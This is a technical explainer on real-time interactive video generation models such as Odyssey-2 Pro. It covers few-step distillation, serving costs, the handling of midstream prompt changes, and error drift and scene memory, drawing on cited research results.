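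E[ (r(xₛ) − f(xₛ)) · ∂x/∂θ ].

If the student's clips contain too little movement, stillness is more likely under f than under r, and the difference pushes the student towards more movement. The push disappears when the student's videos have the same distribution as real ones.

This phase works badly unless the student can already generate in a few steps. Causal Forcing, the method that fixed the blurring problem, prepared the student by having a causal teacher run all 48 steps for every training clip and storing the results. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues replaced this with a cheaper method in Causal Forcing++. It relies on the fact that all the points on one of the teacher's paths lead to the same finished latent, so the student's predictions from two neighbouring points should agree. The program adds noise to a real latent to get yₛ and has the teacher take one small step, to ŷₛ₊Δ. It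 then adjusts the student G to make the following quantity small:

L = E[ w(s) · ‖ G(yₛ, s, past) − G⁻(ŷₛ₊Δ, s + Δ, past) ‖² ].

Here w(s) is a weight and G⁻ is a slowly updated copy of the student. At s = 1 the latent is already finished, so G returns it unchanged, and training gradually propagates this correct output back to the noisier points. For 80,000 videos, the new method cut this phase from about 11,600 GPU-hours to 2,900. It also removed the need to store 1,900 gigabytes of teacher output.

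The saving let the team try a harder setting, in which the model generates one latent at a time in two steps instead of a chunk of three latents in four steps. (In the paper, "frame" means a latent, which holds four frames of video.) All speeds in the table are for a single A800, an older data-centre GPU, and exclude decoding.

| Method | Generates | Steps | Frames per second | Delay to first frame | VBench total | VisionReward | Instruction following |
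|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausVid | chunks | 4 | 10.4 | 0.60 s | 81.33 | 5.74 | 12 |
| Self Forcing | chunks | 4 | 10.4 | 0.60 s | 83.74 | 5.82 | 48 |
| Causal Forcing | chunks | 4 | 10.4 | 0.60 s | 84.04 | 6.33 | 56 |
| Causal Forcing++ | single latents | 4 | 8.7 | 0.27 s | 84.10 | 6.80 | 47 |
| Causal Forcing++ | single latents | 2 | 14.1 | 0.27 s | 84.14 | 6.66 | 51 |
| Causal Forcing++ | single latents | 1 | 20.7 | 0.27 s | 83.35 | 5.41 | 38 |

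The delay halves because the model generates less at a time, not because it uses fewer steps. All three versions of Causal Forcing++ use four steps for the first latent, so their delays are the same. Fewer steps raise the frame rate, however. Based on the frame rates once the video is running, each chunk takes more than a second to generate, while each latent in the two-step version takes less than 0.3 seconds.

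Using two steps reduces quality only a little. The VBench total is practically the same as for Causal Forcing and VisionReward is higher, but instruction following falls from 56 to 51, a drawback for a model that people steer with text. With one step, all three scores are lower than Causal Forcing's.

Even a four-step model can skip some of its computation. Tan, Qin and Hu (2026), in *ScoutCache*, run only the first layer of the network at the third step and estimate the contribution of the remaining layers. They also read only about half of the cached frames and build part of the cache from fewer tokens. Together these changes make Self Forcing up to 2.28 times as fast without retraining.

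Lin and colleagues had already cut generation to one step in June 2025 with a different method, APT2. After a phase of consistency training like the one above, they trained the model against a second network, which was trained to distinguish its videos from real ones. Their model takes the previous latent and the noise for the next one as input, so a single pass both generates the new latent and fills the cache for the old one. With 8 billion parameters, it generated 24 frames per second at 736 by 416 pixels on one H100, or at 720p on eight, with a delay of 0.16 to 0.17 seconds. CausVid, with 5 billion parameters, reached 9.4 frames per second at 640 by 352, with a delay of 1.3 seconds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one-step generation can still create visible defects, which may stay in the scene for a long time.

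### Hardware for a larger model

With so few steps, denoising no longer takes most of the time. Chou and colleagues timed every stage of the two-step Causal Forcing++ on a B200. The two denoising passes took 83 milliseconds, the extra pass for the cache took 42, and decoding one latent into four frames took 147. The total was 272 milliseconds, and would have been 189 even if denoising were instant.

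Chou and colleagues replaced the decoder with a much simpler one that takes about a millisecond. This works because the transformer's output already contains most of what the picture requires. Each model needs its own version of the new decoder. The new decoder, the faster cache update and better use of the GPU together reduced the total to 36 milliseconds at similar quality. A version with 14 billion parameters takes 158 milliseconds on one B200 and 45 on eight. These times are for four frames at 832 by 480 pixels, so they are not comparable with Pro's time per frame. The method appeared in November 2026, ten months after Pro, and these versions were tested without any user instructions. When they applied the same techniques to a small open world model that users steer with a camera, the delay was 52 milliseconds on eight GPUs.

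Runway's commercial system from 2026 runs a much larger model than Lin and colleagues did. The model has 57 billion parameters and generates talking characters at 704 by 1088 pixels and 24 frames per second on four H100s, half as many as Lin and colleagues used for 720p. Three GPUs run the transformer while the fourth decodes the previous latent. In seven weeks of use, 99.5 percent of sessions that lasted at least a second averaged more than 23.5 frames per second. The first matching frame appears about half a second after speech arrives. But the task is narrower than Odyssey's, since the model animates a single character from sound and doesn't have to carry out whatever a user types. *Vidu S1* (2026), which also generates talking characters, reports 42 frames per second at 540p on RTX 5090 desktop cards, with three denoising steps.

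Odyssey has described its own approach only for Odyssey-2 Max. According to Cameron, the company distilled Max to a small number of denoising steps and built a proprietary KV cache that lets it run in real time. It also used "roofline estimates from the very beginning" to make sure the finished model would be fast enough on the intended hardware. Odyssey hasn't disclosed the number of steps, the cache length or the hardware.

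A roofline estimate calculates the fastest speed a chip could reach, given the amount of arithmetic a program needs and the amount of data it has to move. The arithmetic for one latent, leaving out attention, is roughly

2 × parameters × tokens per latent × denoising steps.

For Runway's model this gives 2 × 57 billion × 757 × 4, or about 345 trillion operations, close to the 343 trillion that Agarwal and colleagues report. At six latents per second, plus attention, the model needs more operations per second than the theoretical maximum of one H100. Their optimised software reaches about 40 percent of that maximum.

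The same calculation shows why these decisions have to come before training. In the example with 3,520 tokens per latent, a four-step model at 22 frames per second needs about 155 trillion operations per second for every billion parameters. An H100 at 40 percent of its maximum could run a model with about five billion parameters, not counting attention or decoding. If the encoder halved the grid once more in each direction, the same GPU could run one with about 20 billion. A developer can't easily change the encoder after training, because the network has learned to work with its latents.

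Cameron says Pro still runs in real time despite being larger. It must do considerably more arithmetic per second than Odyssey-2 unless Odyssey reduced the number of tokens or denoising steps. The company may also have used more or faster GPUs, but it hasn't explained how it kept Pro fast enough. Max has three times as many parameters as Pro, so it needs about three times as much arithmetic for each latent if everything else is the same.

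### What an hour of video costs to serve

Odyssey has given running costs for two of its other models. In May 2025, Cameron put the infrastructure cost of Odyssey-1 at $1 to $2 per user-hour, depending on video quality, and said it was falling fast. In June 2026, Hawke demonstrated Agora-1, the company's multiplayer model, live on a single H100. Hawke put the cost at roughly $1.50 an hour, according to Air Street Press's summary.

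These figures are hard to compare because Agora-1 serves several people at once. The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation* describes it as a game for four players. If all four share one GPU, the cost is less than 40 cents per player-hour. Hawke also estimated that $30 a month would buy ten to fifteen hours of play, or $2 to $3 an hour, which is more than the price of the GPU alone.

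Idle GPUs can account for part of such a gap. Agarwal and colleagues report that a new group of GPUs for Runway's service takes a median of six and a half minutes to get ready, much longer than a typical session. The company therefore has to keep spare groups running for users who haven't arrived yet, and each group serves only one user at a time. At Hawke's price for an H100, the four GPUs in a group would cost $6 an hour even with no idle time.

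Odyssey hasn't published Pro's running cost or how many GPUs each stream uses. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, a full 150-second stream would cost the company about 6 cents on one H100 and 50 cents on eight.

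## Changing the video while it runs

A model can generate video fast enough for playback and still fail to follow a prompt typed while the video runs. The next latent has to fit both the recent frames and the new prompt, which describe different scenes. The open models that researchers have tested often give the old frames too much weight, so the scene doesn't change. If a model gives the prompt too much weight, the video suddenly shows a different woman in a different room.

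### From the typed sentence to the next latent

A program sends a midstream prompt to Odyssey with the "interact" command, which accepts only text. Once the service has processed the text, it returns the "acknowledged prompt", which confirms that the text arrived but not that the video has changed.

The service may also rewrite the user's prompt through "prompt expansion", which normally means that a language model turns a short request into a detailed description. Customers with a special privilege can turn this off for new streams, leaving only a safety check. Odyssey's documentation doesn't explain whether midstream prompts are expanded too. Expansion would help with a request like "Pet the cat", which is phrased as an order and hardly describes a scene.

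A text encoder then converts the words into embeddings, which condition the next latent. Cameron has disclosed conditioning on embeddings for Odyssey-2 Max but not for Pro.

Open models show how this can work. In *LongLive* (2025), a streaming system from Nvidia and four universities, two kinds of attention alternate through the network. Cross-attention connects the picture to the words. For a patch with the query q, it computes

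Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d).

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of word j, and d is the length of the query. Self-attention uses the same formula, but its keys and values come from the current chunk and the KV cache of earlier frames. A new prompt immediately replaces the keys and values of the words, but the cache still holds the old scene.

At a switch, the old scene also makes up most of what the model can attend to. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Old Scene Lives in the Cache*, ran LongLive with chunks of three latents and a cache of nine, which held the first three in the video and the latest six. When the model generates the first chunk after a switch, all nine cached latents show the old scene, and they account for three quarters of the patches available to self-attention.

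Park, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, write the conflict as a product. If zₖ is the next chunk, then

p(zₖ | noisy zₖ, past, new prompt) ∝ p(zₖ | noisy zₖ, past) · p(new prompt | zₖ, past).

The factor without the prompt is large for chunks that continue the video smoothly, and the factor with the prompt is large for chunks that fit the new words. If a white teddy bear has to turn black, no chunk makes both factors large, because toys in recorded video don't change colour. The prompt "The woman paints her face with green paint" should be easier, since a series of ordinary frames can show her face gradually turning green.

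### Clear the cache, keep it or recompute it

LongLive compared three ways of handling the cache when the prompt changes, using ten-second videos with the change after five seconds. The CLIP score in the table is a model's rating of how well a picture matches a text.

| Cache at the switch | Background consistency | Subject consistency | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 92.75 | 89.59 | 28.95 |
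| Kept | 94.77 | 93.69 | 25.92 |
| Recomputed | 94.81 | 94.04 | 27.87 |

With an empty cache, the model follows the new prompt, but the picture jumps. The video stays smooth if the model keeps the old cache, but it then responds to the prompt late or not at all.

*LongLive* attributes this to information from the old prompt remaining in the cache. Cross-attention keeps adding that information to the patches, and self-attention carries it forward, so the cache stores it along with the picture. LongLive therefore runs the latest frames through the network again with the new prompt and stores the new keys and values, leaving the frames themselves unchanged. For a ten-second video with one switch, this adds about 6 percent to the running time. It keeps all of the consistency and recovers about two thirds of the difference in CLIP score between the other two methods.

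The developers also trained the model on prompt changes. During training, the model extended its own video five seconds at a time, up to a minute, and the prompt changed once at a random point. At that point, the program recomputed the cache and also gave the new prompt to the teacher model, so that training matched actual use. Training a network of 1.3 billion parameters this way took 32 GPU-days.

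The team then tested LongLive on 160 one-minute videos with six prompts each. Its CLIP score fell from 28.9 in the first ten seconds to 24.3 in the last ten. Self Forcing, which had neither the recomputation nor the long training, fell from 28.5 to 23.2. Some of LongLive's one-point lead at the end may come from a cleaner picture, because Self Forcing's picture deteriorates in long videos whatever the prompt.

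A cheaper method skips the recomputation and makes the change of text gradual. *Advancing Narrative Long Video Generation via Training-Free Identity-Aware Memory* (2026) blends the keys of the two prompts in cross-attention,

K = (1 − α)K_old + αK_new,

and does the same with the values. This gives a smoother transition, but it does nothing about the old frames in the cache.

### Why the old scene survives

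Two studies from November 2026 found that the old frames are the main problem. Park and colleagues used a language model to write 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a horse walking and then running, or a sunny street turning rainy. Each video lasted ten seconds, and the prompt changed halfway through. To check whether the new state appeared, they used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. In a separate check on 100 videos, its answers matched human labels 86 percent of the time.

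Self Forcing never made the requested change in 80 percent of the videos, and LongLive never did in 64 percent, even though it recomputes its cache. Only 4 percent of Self Forcing's changes and 11 percent of LongLive's appeared after the first two chunks, or about 1.5 seconds.

The cache doesn't explain every failure. Even when the team hid it completely while regenerating the chunk at the switch, 75 percent of the changes appeared with Self Forcing and 78 percent with LongLive. Hiding it made no difference to lighting changes, which the underlying model may be bad at.

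To measure the pull of the old frames, Park and colleagues fixed the noisy latent and compared the model's predictions under the two prompts. With G for the model's prediction, they computed

ρ = ‖G(past, new) − G(past, old)‖ / ‖G(no past, new) − G(no past, old)‖.

A value of 1 means that the past doesn't weaken the prompt at all. At the first denoising step, ρ averaged 0.18 for Self Forcing and 0.27 for LongLive. The LongLive figure was measured after the recomputation, so leftover text can't account for most of the effect. A single earlier chunk lowered ρ to 0.28 for Self Forcing and 0.42 for LongLive. Park and colleagues call this weakening of the prompt context inertia.

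The prompt also has the most effect at the first step. Without past frames, switching the prompt changes Self Forcing's prediction by 62 percent of the chunk's magnitude at the first of its four steps, 19 percent at the second, and 3 percent at the fourth. So if the old frames suppress a change at the first step, it is unlikely to appear later.

Zhou and colleagues tested the cache by replacing parts of it. In their videos, a person or animal moves to new surroundings. For instance, a businessman with a cup goes from a city street to an aquarium. When they recomputed the entire cache under the new prompt, at least one of three specified old objects remained in all 32 videos. Replacing the cache with that of a newly generated target scene removed all three objects in 31 videos, but it also changed the people, and the similarity of their faces to the originals fell from 0.73 to 0.35.

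Their own method, Molt Forcing, keeps only the cached patches that show the subject and takes the surroundings from a new scene. It cleared 30 of the 32 videos, with a face similarity of 0.59. But it needs five extra passes of about 1.1 seconds each at every switch, which is too slow for a live stream.

### Correcting the prediction

Park and colleagues leave the cache alone and correct the model's prediction. Their method, residual guidance, estimates how the last chunk would look if the model redrew it under the new prompt with no past. The program adds a lot of noise to the finished chunk zₖ₋₁, has the model denoise it in one pass with an empty cache, and subtracts the original:

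r = G(noisy zₖ₋₁, no past, new prompt) − zₖ₋₁.

It then adds this residual to the prediction for the next chunk. At denoising step i, the corrected prediction is

G(noisy zₖ, past, new prompt) + λᵢr,

where λ is 1 at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0 at the last two.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose one value in the latent represents brightness and is 0.9 for the white bear. Without the past frames, the model redraws that spot at 0.2, so the residual r is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. With the past frames, it predicts 0.85 for the next chunk, and adding r lowers this to 0.15. At the second step, the old frames might pull the prediction back to 0.5, and adding half of r lowers it to 0.15 again. The last two steps run without correction, so the cache can help preserve the bear's shape and the bed it is sitting on. The program repeats this procedure for every chunk until the next prompt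 arrives.

The team tried this on seven open models, all derived from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. The table gives the percentage of prompt changes that appeared in the video without and with residual guidance. It leaves out prompts that a model couldn't draw even as an opening prompt.

| Model | Cache at a switch | One changed attribute | Three-event story | Six prompts in a minute |
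|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | Kept | 10.6 → 56.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Causal Forcing | Kept | 14.7 → 55.8 | not tested | not tested |
| MemFlow | Kept | 21.0 → 49.3 | 38.5 → 65.9 | 58.7 → 72.4 |
| Infinity-RoPE | Cut to the opening and the last frame | 14.8 → 57.8 | 40.2 → 58.6 | 60.9 → 78.3 |
| LongLive | Recomputed | 29.6 → 62.2 | 51.1 → 68.7 | 63.1 → 82.6 |
| SWIFT | Special switching method | 25.2 → 66.7 | 50.5 → 65.4 | 69.3 → 82.3 |
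| Anchor Forcing | Rebuilt from stored states | 32.8 → 60.6 | 53.8 → 73.2 | 76.5 → 87.1 |

All the models are worse at changing one attribute of something already on screen than at producing new actions or new scenes. Residual guidance helps in every case, including on models with their own switching methods, but about four in ten attribute changes still fail.

The extra pass makes the chunks after a switch 13 to 16 percent slower on an H100. Self Forcing still generates 21.7 frames per second and LongLive 18.2, both faster than their playback rate of 16.

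Residual guidance also makes unrequested changes. Park and colleagues measured how much the picture changed outside the object in question. Residual guidance raised this figure from 0.026 to 0.089 for Self Forcing and from 0.021 to 0.046 for LongLive. Removing the past made nearly every requested change appear, but raised the figure to 0.191 for Self Forcing and 0.163 for LongLive. In a test with 20 raters, residual guidance won 73 percent of comparisons on following the prompt and 71 percent on overall preference, with ties counting as half. It did slightly worse than the original models on avoiding unwanted changes. The raters saw only five still frames from each video, so they couldn't judge whether the motion was smooth.

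More noise makes the video follow the new prompt more closely but keep less of the existing scene. At 700 on a scale of 1,000, a yellow neon sign stays yellow despite the new prompt. At 850, the setting in all the main tests, the sign changes colour and keeps its shape, and at 1,000 its shape changes. Some requests still fail. A cloud that should vanish stays in the sky, perhaps because its outline survives the noise. In another video, planets appear as requested, but a cup that the new prompt doesn't mention turns into a ringed planet.

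### What carries over to Odyssey-2 Pro

Pro has to use earlier frames to hold a scene together, so it faces the same conflict. But the open models' failure rates can't be applied directly to Pro, because all seven are small and come from one parent model, which learned to make clips from a single fixed prompt. Pro is probably larger, and Cameron says it learned partly from interaction data. With enough examples of instructions followed by the right change, a model could learn to give new instructions more weight. Such training may not be enough, though, since LongLive also trained with prompt switches and still missed about 70 percent of the single-attribute changes.

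Odyssey hasn't disclosed what Pro does with its cache when the prompt changes, or how often midstream prompts work. At the release, Cameron described interactions as "faster and richer" than in Odyssey-2 but gave no measurements. The company's examples are mostly events, such as painting a face or petting a cat, which open models handle better than changes to attributes. Anyone with access to the developer interface could test Pro on pairs of prompts like those of Park and colleagues.

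Pro's "interact" command also has no setting that lets developers choose between a smooth continuation and a sharper break. By contrast, Reactor, which hosts a later version of LongLive, documents a "shot" command that swaps the prompt at the next chunk but keeps the scene's attention memory. Reactor recommends it for changes within the same world, such as a new action or camera move.

### How to word a midstream prompt

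The best public evidence of how Pro itself responds is Odyssey's prompting guide, *Interaction Tips*, although it relies on single examples that the company selected. In one pair of videos, the midstream prompt "puts on glasses" makes the person repeat the action in a loop, while "is wearing glasses" gives a stable result. According to Odyssey, the model treats the first wording as an event that keeps happening and the second as a state that is already true.

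The way the model receives text probably explains this, though Odyssey hasn't confirmed it. If the prompt conditions every new latent, as it does in Odyssey-2 Max, the instruction to put on glasses remains in the input after the person has put them on, with nothing to mark it as done. In most videos of somebody putting on glasses, the person starts without them, so the model may take the glasses off to put them on again. The prompt "is wearing glasses" requires no further change once the glasses are on.

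One of Odyssey's sample programs uses action verbs, including "The cat stretches" and "The cat yawns", but it sends a new prompt every three seconds. The next prompt may take effect before a loop becomes noticeable. Some repetition is useful for painting a face. If this explanation is right, a program could send "puts on glasses" to start the action and "is wearing glasses" a few seconds later to end it.

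Most of the prompts in Park and colleagues' tests also described the new state or activity, and the open models often didn't follow them. In Odyssey's example, the glasses do appear, so Pro can make at least some changes of this kind. One successful video doesn't show how reliably it can make them.

In its guide, Odyssey recommends that opening prompts describe the subject, action, setting, style, camera, framing, focus and mood in as much detail as possible. It says informal descriptions such as "1960s cartoon" or "Minecraft style" also work. In the guide's example of a man walking his dog through an alley, changing only the style in the prompt to dark fantasy or film noir also changes the setting, the man's clothes and the dog.

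### Negative prompts, images and famous characters

A negative prompt lists what the model should leave out. Odyssey's example starts with a prompt for an oak tree in a strong wind and adds "Negative prompt: dark, stormy, or threatening atmosphere". The title of the result changes from "Standing Strong in the Storm" to "Gentle Wind, Silent Oak". If the new title fits the video, the negative prompt also weakened the wind, even though the prompt still included a strong one.

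Many diffusion models process a negative prompt separately and steer the prediction away from it:

G(negative) + w · (G(positive) − G(negative)), with w greater than 1.

This takes two passes for each denoising step, which is a lot of computation for real-time video. Odyssey puts the exclusion in the prompt itself and doesn't explain what the service does with it. Naming an unwanted object can have the opposite effect. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, objects named in negated sentences sometimes reappeared after the program had discarded the old cache, so the team stopped naming them. Odyssey demonstrates negative prompts only at the start of a stream.

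A user can start a stream with an image of up to 25 megabytes in most common formats, according to Odyssey's *Examples*. Because "interact" accepts only text, a user can't add another image later without starting a new stream. Odyssey hasn't explained how Pro uses the image. The simplest method would be to encode it as a latent and treat it as the first past frame. The image would then set details that no prompt mentions, such as a cat's markings, but it would also make them harder to change with text instructions.

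Odyssey acknowledges one limitation in the guide, which concerns conflicts within a single prompt. It requested a silhouette in front of a setting sun for each of three subjects. "A man" produces a proper silhouette, but the figure looks less like one with "an Italian plumber" and even less with "Mario", and the picture also becomes less realistic. Odyssey explains that with unreal subjects and actions, the model often prioritizes depicting them accurately over following the requested style.

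The training data may be responsible. Pictures of Mario nearly always show bright colours and a visible face, so the model may associate his name with that style, and a black outline would hide most of what identifies him. Leaving out the name doesn't fully solve the problem, since even "an Italian plumber" makes the silhouette worse.

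## How long a scene holds together

Each new frame in a stream depends on frames the model generated earlier, so an error in one frame can carry over into later ones. If the woman's cheek comes out slightly too red, the model has to continue from that redder cheek. Over a long rollout, such errors can accumulate until the colours turn garish, faces change or the picture breaks down, a problem called drift.

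Scenes lose coherence over time in large part because teacher forcing trains the model on real past frames, while in use it generates new frames from its own earlier ones. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem exposure bias.

In the Odyssey-1 announcement, Cameron writes that language models are less affected by accumulating errors because text has a more limited range of states. A language model chooses each word fragment from a fixed list, so a small numerical error disappears unless it changes which fragment the model chooses. The numbers in a video latent can take any value, so small errors remain.

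### How small errors add up

A toy model shows why the length of a stream matters so much. Let e(t) be the error in frame t, λ the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks from one frame to the next, and ε the new error that each frame adds. Then

e(t+1) = λe(t) + ε.

Starting from no error, the total after n frames is nε if λ = 1, and ε(λⁿ − 1)/(λ − 1) otherwise. At 22 frames per second, this gives:

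| λ | After 5 seconds (110 frames) | After 30 seconds (660 frames) | After 150 seconds (3,300 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 67ε | 100ε | 100ε |
| 1 | 110ε | 660ε | 3,300ε |
| 1.002 | 123ε | 1,370ε | about 365,000ε |

After five seconds the three cases still look much alike, so a test on short clips reveals little about a long stream. Making each frame more accurate doesn't help much if λ is above 1. At 1.002, the error doubles about every 16 seconds, so halving the per-frame error ε only delays the same damage by about 16 seconds. If λ is below 1, the model shrinks old errors and the total error levels off.

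The toy model uses one number, which can't describe a picture in which some errors fade while others grow. λ also changes with the size of the error. A model may correct a small error but make a large one worse, because the large one takes it further from its training data. The error can't grow forever, since a ruined picture can't get much worse. And because a scene can continue in many acceptable ways, there is no single correct frame to measure the error against.

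The formula also assumes that all the errors push in the same direction. If they were random and independent, many would cancel out, and the typical total after 3,300 frames with λ = 1 would be about 57ε. *LongForcing* (2026), a study from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, found that across 20 videos from one open model, the average latent values tended to drift in the same direction and the late frames became oversaturated.

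The same study describes drift in terms of probabilities. Let b be the chance that a scene has already degraded, a the chance that a good scene degrades in the next interval, and η the chance that a degraded one recovers. Then

next b = (1 − b)a + b(1 − η).

Suppose a stream has a 1 percent chance of degrading each second. With no recovery, 78 percent of streams will have degraded after 150 seconds. If degraded streams have a 9 percent chance of recovering each second, the degraded share levels off at 10 percent. A stable model must therefore recover from bad frames as well as avoid making them.

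### Training on the model's own output

Self Forcing, published in June 2025, makes training more like actual use by having the model generate its own training clips chunk by chunk, each from its own earlier chunks. Distribution matching then scores the whole clip. CausVid used the same kind of score, but its student generated the training clips from noisy real frames. Huang and colleagues argue that CausVid was therefore correcting videos unlike those the model produces in use.

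Tracing back through every computation in a clip would take too much memory. Instead, the program picks one denoising step at random for each clip, treats its output as the finished picture, and computes corrections for that step alone. It also treats the cached past as fixed, so it doesn't calculate how a change to one chunk would affect the next.

According to *Frechet Forcing* (2026), streaming world models stay coherent for roughly the length of their training clips, then drift, fade to black or dissolve into texture. These clips last only about five seconds. In *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues measured drift in 30-second videos made from 128 prompts, using the difference in imaging quality, an automatic picture score, between the first and last five seconds.

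| Method | Specific training for long videos | Drift (lower is better) | Frame quality | Temporal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Forcing | No | 4.36 | 59.58 | 89.26 |
| Self Forcing | No | 2.21 | 61.49 | 85.35 |
| Trajectory Forcing | No | 1.38 | 65.46 | 90.39 |
| LongLive | Yes | 0.60 | 66.07 | 81.33 |
| Rolling Forcing | Yes | 0.56 | 65.36 | 82.04 |

Causal Forcing improved on Self Forcing in five-second clips but drifts about twice as much over 30 seconds. The two methods with long training drift least but have the lowest temporal quality. That score includes the amount of motion, so their videos may drift less partly because they contain less motion.

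Drift also has causes other than exposure bias. Wang and colleagues point out that colour shifts and blur have appeared even in models trained on their own output. In their method, early denoising steps, which settle the layout, use rough versions of the previous chunks, and later steps use more refined ones. This reduces drift compared with Self Forcing but makes generation about 12 percent slower.

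The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes Rolling Forcing as denoising several upcoming frames together in a moving window. This is a drawback for an interactive product because, as Huang and colleagues warn, methods of this type have partly generated the next frames before the viewer sees the current one, so a new instruction has less effect on those frames.

### Longer training sequences

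Scoring only short stretches of video can miss slow changes. In a portrait of a woman, every five seconds could pass for real footage while her face slowly turned into somebody else's. *LongForcing* proves more generally that two models can match on every short window and still produce entirely different long videos. It therefore trains a teacher that can score about 20 seconds at once, and uses it to correct equally long rollouts by the student.

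For text-to-video, moving from five-second to longer training cut the study's drift score at 59 seconds from 67.46 to 31.91. Twenty raters preferred the 20-second version in 72 percent of comparisons and the five-second version in 16 percent. On one-minute rollouts of an interactive model, a score for following the user's key presses rose from 64 to 88. But with ten-second training, that score fell to 56, and 30-second text-to-video clips also got worse. Each training length used a separately trained teacher, so differences between the teachers may explain some of this unevenness.

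Long training also takes a lot of compute. The teacher for the interactive models took 256 GPUs, and it needs long videos. *Frechet Forcing* explains why it is hard to find a suitable model to evaluate the student's output. An outside video model has no information about the user's actions, and the world model's original network drifts in the same way as the student, so it can't correct the student.

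Drift also depends on which parts of a rollout the training corrects. In tests of *Vorch-Streamer* (2026), a system that generates people with sound, correcting the whole rollout gave a drift score of 0.029, correcting five random blocks gave 0.070, and correcting only the last five gave 0.137. In that last case, the model had to recover from earlier mistakes that training had never addressed.

Developers have reported much longer runs, but the evidence is weaker. The *LongForcing* team ran its interactive model for up to 24 hours and showed selected frames, but didn't measure quality over that time. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026), which introduces LingBot-World 2.0, reports an hour-long session with no visible decay. But in ten-minute comparisons in *LongForcing*, a 14-billion-parameter version of LingBot-World 2.0 produced oversaturated colours and repetitive textures.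 Each team chose its own examples, so neither result shows how a typical session would go.

### What Odyssey has done about drift

Odyssey-1's final training on a small set of places made it more stable but less general, which is why Cameron calls it a "narrow distribution model". In the toy model, this training probably lowered λ, because a slightly wrong frame would still resemble one of those places, making it easier to get back to a normal picture. Odyssey-2 and Pro can't use this method because their users can ask for any subject.

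Cameron says the final training stage of Odyssey-2 Max deals with small errors that would otherwise accumulate at each step. He doesn't name the method, but this suggests training on the model's own output. He says Max trained on long sequences "with full backpropagation". If that includes backpropagation through the cached past, training could adjust how the model generates an early frame based on errors that frame caused much later, which Self Forcing doesn't do. Odyssey describes the sequences as "up to 20x longer" than in earlier work but doesn't say which work. If the comparison is with five-second clips, the sequences lasted up to 100 seconds.

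Odyssey hasn't said whether Pro had a similar final stage. It has published Pro's consistency scores on PAI-Bench, a test of video models for robotics and other physical uses. Pro scored 94.67 for keeping the subject the same and 95.84 for the background, compared with 93.40 and 92.30 for Odyssey-2. Max scored slightly lower than Pro, at 94.15 and 94.08, even though the announcement describes consistency as improving with scale. Odyssey doesn't give the length of the videos it tested, so these scores don't show how long Pro's scenes last. The same table lists all three models as capable of "120+ seconds of generation", which is a minimum and doesn't describe the quality at that point.

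### When the camera comes back

A video can stay sharp and still lose track of what is in the scene. Suppose the camera turns from the woman to a window for ten seconds and then turns back. Even if drift hasn't degraded the picture, the model needs memory to show the same woman sitting there with the same green paint on her face.

If the KV cache holds only the latest five seconds, it no longer contains her face, and the model generates a new one from the prompt. Keeping the opening frame permanently would preserve her face but not the paint she put on later. Some world models therefore store the structure of the scene separately and use it to generate new views. *AlayaWorld* (2026) notes that this also reduces drift, because the model no longer depends only on earlier frames. Odyssey hasn't said that Pro has such a store. Cameron says Max combines "local and global context", but doesn't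 explain how far back the global context goes.

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, June 2026) is the most detailed public comparison of drift and memory. It covers twelve interactive world models, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, but no Odyssey model. Each of its 1,006 test cases combines a starting picture with 10 to 60 seconds of movement commands.

To measure drift, the program scores every frame and averages the scores over three-second windows, each starting one second after the last. The drift is

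D = (best window − worst window) / best window.

If the best window scores 0.60 and the worst 0.48, the drift is 20 percent. The windows overlap so that a short collapse isn't split between two of them and averaged away. Comparing only the beginning and end would miss some failures. Happy Oyster, for example, dipped after about five seconds and then partly recovered. However, longer videos tend to show more drift even at the same rate of decay, because they contain more windows. The aesthetic score might also fall when the camera moves from a garden into a bare corridor, even if nothing has gone wrong.

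The memory test moves the camera away and then back. The program builds one 3D point cloud from the outward journey and another from the return, aligns them, and measures how much of the original geometry reappears and how much of the returning geometry was there before. Two reconstructions of the same place never match exactly, so the program compares the mismatch with the normal spacing of the points. For example, if random halves of the original cloud are 2 centimetres apart on average and the returning cloud is 4 centimetres from the original, the score for what reappears is 0.5.

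The table gives first-person scores out of 100 for short rollouts (up to 15 seconds) and long ones (more than 30 seconds). The visual score combines picture quality with drift.

| Model | Visual: short → long | Following actions: short → long | Memory: short → long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 68 → 64 | 77 → 77 | 80 → 62 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 74 → 65 | 92 → 89 | 74 → 54 |
| Happy Oyster | 69 → 63 | 89 → 87 | 67 → 41 |
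| LingBot-World 2.0 | 72 → 64 | 90 → 90 | 72 → 35 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 73 → 63 | 92 → 90 | 73 → 30 |
| SANA-WM-AR | 77 → 71 | 70 → 72 | 71 → 57 |
| Average of all twelve | 72 → 62 | 83 → 80 | 65 → 41 |

Memory deteriorates much faster than picture quality or control. After 30 seconds, Matrix-Game 3.0 still follows commands well but has lost more than half of its memory score, although its paper's title includes the phrase "long-horizon memory". SANA-WM-AR's imaging score is practically the same in the first and last three seconds of a one-minute video, but its memory score falls. With physics added to the benchmark, Genie 3 has the best overall first-person score, 70.3, just ahead of Lyra 2.0, and Happy Oyster leads in third person with 70.7. Happy Oyster is an Alibaba product, and Alibaba researchers led the benchmark project.

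A program could run a similar test on Pro by sending movement commands as midstream prompts, since Yume 1.5, one of the twelve models, also receives its commands as text. A low score might mean that Pro had not followed the camera instruction correctly, so the test would first have to check that the camera had returned. Odyssey's portrait example uses a steady camera and requires little memory.

### What the 150-second limit means

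Odyssey limits every stream to 150 seconds, whatever it contains, so the limit doesn't show how long Pro can hold a scene together. A scene could fall apart well before then, or it might have stayed intact for much longer. When the time is up, the program receives a "session_timeout" error or a message that its "credit lease" has expired, both of which concern how the service is run.

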